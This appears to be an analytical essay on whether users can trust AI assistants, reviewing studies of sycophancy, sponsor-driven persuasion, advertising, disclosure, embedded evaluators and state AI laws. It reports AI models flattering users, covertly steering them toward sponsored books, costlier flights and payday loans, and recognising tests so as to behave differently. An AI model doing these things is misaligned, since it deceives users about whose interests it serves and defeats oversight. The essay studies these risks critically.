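*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared an ordinary assistant, GPT-5.4-mini without special instructions, with an "objective" version told to put accuracy before agreement and two sycophantic versions. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the objective version finished with the right answer 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version and 8.7% for the most sycophantic one.

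Yet when 200 people each discussed policy questions such as the four-day week with one of the four versions, they rated the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than each of the others. They also trusted it about half a point less than the ordinary version on a five-point scale. The sycophantic versions did not score significantly better than the ordinary one on any of these measures. In a second study, 198 people used the assistants for feedback on emails, and the quality of their final drafts did not differ detectably between versions.

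The ordinary assistant already sided with users' stated views in 72% to 80% of cases across three sets of test questions. Together with the earlier experiments, this suggests that assistants lose more trust by disagreeing with users than they gain by flattering them beyond the usual level. A developer might therefore see its ratings fall if its assistant stopped giving in to users' views, which gives developers a reason not to make that change.

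Naveed and Fain's results do not show that people prefer inaccurate assistants. They measured accuracy in separate tests, and participants could not have used the policy questions to recognise a more accurate assistant because those questions had no correct answers. The objective version may also have expressed disagreement less warmly. If tone was the problem, a developer might be able to fix it without reducing accuracy.

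### Assistants that work for a sponsor

Users notice when an assistant is disagreeable, but one that serves a sponsor, like the holiday assistant that favours paying hotels, may be pleasant throughout. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested a similar situation by having 2,012 American e-book readers choose a book from a real catalogue, using either a search page or a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models. They randomly designated a fifth of the books as "sponsored", so someone choosing blindly would pick one about 20% of the time.

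| What participants used | Picked a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade subtly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

A participant's detection score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero. Only 22.3% of the people who faced open persuasion without labels reported any bias.

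Moving from a search page to a chatbot made no significant difference by itself. Instructing the chatbot to persuade had a large effect, which did not differ significantly between the five models. The models praised the sponsored books lavishly, but the tactics most closely linked to success were adding caveats to the other books and describing them flatly. A user would struggle to notice this because she would need to know how the chatbot would have described those books without a sponsor.

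The labels and warning reduced sponsored picks by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. They may still have had a modest effect, especially as the labelled and unlabelled groups took part in separate rounds some weeks apart. Even with both, more than half of people chose a sponsored book.

Participants could then swap their book for a dollar, and those the chatbot had persuaded kept theirs about as often as the others. When they learned about the steering, the share who kept the book fell by only about five percentage points. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign of real conviction. It may also reflect the low stakes, since the sponsored book was one of a handful of titles that matched the person's request, and it cost them nothing. In both cases, people's satisfaction with their choice was a poor guide to whose interests the chatbot had served. The experiment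 covered one session and one cheap product. Regular users might become more suspicious, but a real advertiser could match products to people instead of promoting them at random.

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models as assistants on a flight-booking site, with no human participants. The site's standing instructions suggested favouring certain airlines but did not require it. Given a choice between a cheap flight and a comparable sponsored one at nearly twice the price, 18 of the models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. Developers have since replaced these models, so the differences between them matter more than the exact rates.

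On average, the models recommended the expensive flight 64.1% of the time to users who seemed well-off and 48.6% of the time to users who seemed poorer. This weakens another kind of evidence people use, how an assistant has treated their friends, because an assistant that served a friend well may treat someone with a different job differently.

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on ten open models and two from OpenAI. The open models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials and the OpenAI models in 53.0%. When the researchers added a short request to the user's message, asking the model to list every flight in a neutral comparison table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one, the rates fell to 1.0% and zero. The starting rates are uncertain because another model classified the answers, and the open models' rate ranged from 47% to 71%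 depending on the classifier. But the request worked with every classifier the researchers used.

The models could evidently find the better flight, so their original advice was a failure of alignment rather than competence. The remedy is simple, but the user has to tell the assistant exactly what to aim for, which is easy when the best choice depends only on price and much harder for a novel or a holiday. The user also has to think to ask, and most of the book buyers didn't realize anything was wrong.

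Maier and colleagues describe a worse case, in which the operator told the models to promote payday lenders and the user was in financial distress. The two OpenAI models brought up the loans in all 200 trials, and the open models did so in 958 of 1,000. The researchers counted these mentions with a keyword search, which may have included a few warnings as promotions. They did not test the table request in this case, and argued that someone in such distress is poorly placed to compare options.

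Users can judge some aspects of alignment, such as whether a flight is cheap, if they know what to compare. They are much worse at judging whether an assistant is acting in their interest. Friendliness and agreement are poor guides because a misaligned assistant can offer both. Salvi and colleagues could measure the steering because they knew which books were sponsored and could compare hundreds of conversations, but a user normally sees only her own. None of these experiments followed people for months, so they don't show how much users learn with practice.

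### Advertising in real assistants

The researchers wrote the instructions in these experiments themselves, so the results do not show that any company steers its users this way. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, reviewed what companies had published about their practices by May 2026. OpenAI showed some users labelled ads below ChatGPT's answers and said that the ads did not influence the answers. Microsoft also placed ads below Copilot's answers. Anthropic said that Claude would stay free of ads and that advertisers would not influence its responses. Qiu and Mei knew of no public documentation of a product that sells advertisers a place inside the generated text.

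As the companies describe it, current advertising is more like the book chatbot that only put sponsored titles first than the one that argued for them. But users have no easy way to check these descriptions.

Advertising in AI assistants is spreading. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI extended ads in ChatGPT to 31 European markets in August 2026. The researchers asked several AI products 117 real shopping questions, three times each. When ChatGPT recommended something, it expressed a first-person preference, such as "my pick right now is", in 79% of its answers, compared with 7% for Google's Gemini. The audit did not test whether advertisers influenced the recommendations or whether the phrasing made people trust them more. But the phrasing sounds like advice from a friend with good taste, and a shopper who asks only once would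 not discover that the recommended products often changed when the researchers repeated a question a few hours later.

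## Evidence that would justify trust: design, company practice and outside oversight

A user who cannot tell from a conversation whose interests her assistant serves needs evidence from elsewhere. Both the chapter and the conference paper discuss such evidence at three levels: the assistant's design, the developer's practices, and third-party oversight. According to the chapter, action is needed at these levels for users' trust to be well calibrated. Manzini and colleagues add that users need to see evidence of this action. This is a stricter requirement because a safety measure that users never hear about may protect them but gives them no reason to trust.

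### Design

Both texts recommend that developers invest in alignment research. This includes interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI on tasks that people struggle to check. Developers should also test assistants throughout development and monitor them after release.

Most existing tests examine a model by itself. Manzini and colleagues want more tests of what happens when people use an assistant, through experiments, interviews, surveys and monitoring of ordinary use. In the experiment with book buyers, for example, researchers could not have learned from the chatbot's answers alone how few people would notice the steering. Monitoring ordinary use reduces privacy, though, because a person or program has to read people's conversations.

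Neither text calls for developers to remove every human-like feature. Both give the example of an AI tutor whose friendly manner makes young users more willing to work on calculus with it. Both treat this as acceptable if it helps the users reach their own goals without giving them false beliefs about the tutor's competence or alignment.

This condition is sensible but may be hard to meet. In the Reddit study, people who found an assistant more person-like tended to think it more benevolent. If friendliness has that effect on children, a tutor cannot be friendly without changing what they believe about it. A pupil who thinks the tutor is there to help her learn is roughly right if the company built it to teach, but badly wrong if the company built it to keep her subscribed. A developer could give some pupils a plainer version and compare how often each group catches the tutor's mistakes and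 how much calculus it learns.

According to both texts, good design is not enough, partly because large models can behave in ways nobody predicted. Assistants will also meet situations their developers did not plan for, including encounters with other assistants. In the paper's example, two assistants compete for the same concert tickets, and one forces the other into a worse choice by committing first. Developers will also hold a great deal of sensitive information about their users, even if the assistants are perfectly designed.

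### Company practice

Developers therefore need to show that they deserve trust as organisations. Both texts suggest that developers should publish the principles they commit to and create internal review bodies to apply them. The people who test an assistant should work independently of those who build it. A developer should also have a framework for finding and reducing risks, enough money to carry it out, secure infrastructure, and a process for reporting problems after release. It should document its models and say what they are and are not suitable for.

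An independent testing team is much better evidence than published principles, because any company can publish principles, whereas a testing team costs money and may delay a product. Users still depend on the company to act on what the team finds. The wording of a framework matters too, because a company that says it "may consider" pausing development in some situation has not committed itself to anything.

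According to the chapter, companies immediately improve their reputation by making commitments, and face few concrete consequences for breaking them. They may have commercial aims that conflict with their promises, and good reasons to keep some information secret. No company acting alone can deal with wider effects such as job losses. Manzini and colleagues add that companies sometimes develop their internal practices by trial and error, without clear evidence that they work.

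### Can evidence replace trust?

Both texts claim that, in some cases, users can rely largely on evidence and documentation showing that an assistant is capable and aligned, instead of taking the developer's word for it.

Put this way, the claim is almost true by definition, since evidence that demonstrated alignment would leave little to take on trust. Such evidence is hard to produce. Both texts use the idea of "verifiable claims" from *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage and colleagues, 2020). A verifiable claim is a statement about an AI system that is precise enough for others to check against evidence. "We put our users first" is too vague to check, but an auditor with access to the company's accounts could check "No hotel or airline pays us to influence recommendations." Formal proof can support a verifiable claim, and so can test results, records and arguments.

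The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants warns in a footnote that attacking a system can show that a claim about it is false, but a failed attack does not show that the claim is true. A clean result is more reassuring if the test was likely to find any fault that existed. Suppose a user thinks there is a 20% chance that her assistant secretly favours sponsors. If it passes a test that catches 90% of such assistants and never wrongly flags an honest one, the chance falls to about 2%. If the test catches only 10% of them, the chance is still about 18%. A developer's report of "extensive testing" is therefore much less useful if it omits what the tests could have caught.

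A product may also behave differently during a test. Both texts mention Volkswagen's emissions scandal as a betrayal of customers' trust. The company fitted diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Outside researchers exposed the difference by measuring the cars' emissions on the road. AI models can sometimes recognise tests too. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), a post from Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers, lists this among the limitations of testing only a finished model.

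Even if a test is good, users have to trust whoever ran it and reported the results. Most users could not repeat it, and a developer can choose which results to publish. Evidence therefore often shifts trust rather than removing the need for it. Users who no longer depend on a company's good intentions may still depend on its honesty about a test, or on an auditor's competence. This is still an improvement, because a specific claim is easier to expose as a lie than a general claim of goodwill, and a few experts can check it for millions of users. The result is closer to what the paper calls confidence than to trust.

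Manzini and colleagues accept that some trust will always be necessary and describe documentation as a signal of trustworthiness, not full proof. They add, as the chapter does not, that someone has to explain documentation effectively to the public, because it is often written for regulators and experts. The weak effect of "Sponsored" labels on the book buyers suggests that explaining it well will be difficult.

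### What developers publish

Users often have little safety documentation to consult. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers what the public could find out about 30 prominent AI agents at the end of 2025. The researchers looked for eight kinds of safety information on each agent and found nothing in 135 of the 240 cases. The developers of 25 agents disclosed no internal safety results. The researchers found no information about third-party testing for 23 agents, and found such testing documented for only three.

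Half of the agents' developers referred to a safety framework, but only a third as many disclosed any internal safety results. This fits the concern raised in the chapter that companies find it easier to make commitments than to show that they keep them. The agents also fell short on design. For 21 of them, the researchers found no documentation that they disclose by default that they are AI, although both the chapter and the paper describe a broad consensus that AI systems should do this.

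Only four agents (ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use) had their own system card, a document that describes a system's capabilities, risks and tests. A card for the underlying model is a poor substitute, because a model that gives harmless answers in a chat window may become dangerous when a developer connects it to a user's email and bank account.

The index covers public information only, so a developer may have run good tests and kept the results private. Staufer and colleagues gave companies four weeks to correct their entries, but received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. Disclosure varied widely, and they found all eight kinds of safety information for Claude Code but only one kind each for the agents from Manus and Moonshot AI.

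Developers were somewhat more willing to publish evidence of competence. They reported results on capability benchmarks, such as tests of coding or computer use, for nine of the 30 agents, but often disclosed no safety evaluations for those agents. A user may therefore find some evidence that an agent is competent but much less evidence that it is aligned.

### Outside oversight

Both texts conclude that third parties have to check that companies' safeguards work, hold companies to account and give users a way to seek redress. These third parties include regulators, auditors, standards bodies and civil society groups. An auditor can examine records that a company has good reason not to publish. Several auditors can also check each other, so users don't need to trust any one of them as much.

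In autumn 2026, two leading developers began to give outside evaluators more access to their work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some information was commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. Instead, evaluators would see this information and publish their conclusions. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports. But it can require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

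That power can make a large difference. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Redactions mattered less in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR said it had redacted nothing important to its conclusions in that report, apart from the exceptions noted there.

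METR had the right to say when Anthropic used its redaction powers and whether the findings depended significantly on redacted information, so readers knew they were taking METR's word for much of the argument. They also had some evidence of METR's independence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models in mid-July had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

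OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, announced pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's account of its terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from OpenAI's employees only if the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

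The access was narrower than many had hoped. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of an AI safety research group, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. The pilots are also short, while a user may keep an assistant for years as its developer repeatedly updates it. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a pilot of four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes one of six weeks.

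These arrangements partly meet the demand for outsiders to check companies' internal safety work. They provide much less accountability, because the companies chose to invite the evaluators and negotiated the terms. There is also no settled way to fund independent evaluation, as Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges.

The evaluations also cover only part of what users need to know. Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions. The holiday assistant would pass this test, because its developer intends it to favour the paying hotels. OpenAI's first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, so they are unlikely to show whether its ads influence ChatGPT's answers. An auditor would need to examine a developer's contracts and revenue, as well as its models, to find out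 whether it is meeting the duty of loyalty that Lange describes.

### Split responsibility

Many assistants involve several companies, which makes oversight harder. Both texts note that the company training a model controls it but may not foresee every use, while the company building an assistant on it may not have full access to the model. Manzini and colleagues call this the "many hands" problem. The AI Agent Index suggests that the problem is common, since nearly all of its 30 agents relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models.

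HubSpot's Breeze, one example in the index, lets businesses set up their own agents using OpenAI's models. If one of these agents wrongly cancelled a customer's order, the fault might lie in OpenAI's model, HubSpot's software or the business's instructions, and each company could see only part of what happened. HubSpot had commissioned security testing, but Staufer and colleagues found no published methods or results. Evaluators inside OpenAI could examine the model without learning how the business had set up its agent.

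### What the law requires

Some American states are turning practices the chapter recommends into legal duties. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require large developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and will require annual independent audits from 2028.

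These laws address the chapter's criticism that companies can break their commitments without consequences. The Illinois audits come closest to the independent checks it recommends. But California's law is mainly about catastrophic risk, which it defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An assistant that overcharges users for hotels would fall far below that threshold. The laws also focus on developers of the most advanced models, so they leave out many businesses that build assistants on another company's model.

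The laws give users little redress. Under SB 53, only the state's attorney general can sue for the civil penalties, and a penalty does not compensate a user for her losses. She may still have a claim under contract or consumer protection law, but she would need to know that something had gone wrong and work out which company was responsible. A customer of the holiday company would first have to discover that hotels were paying for access to her, and she is unlikely to learn this from the safety frameworks and incident reports that these laws require.
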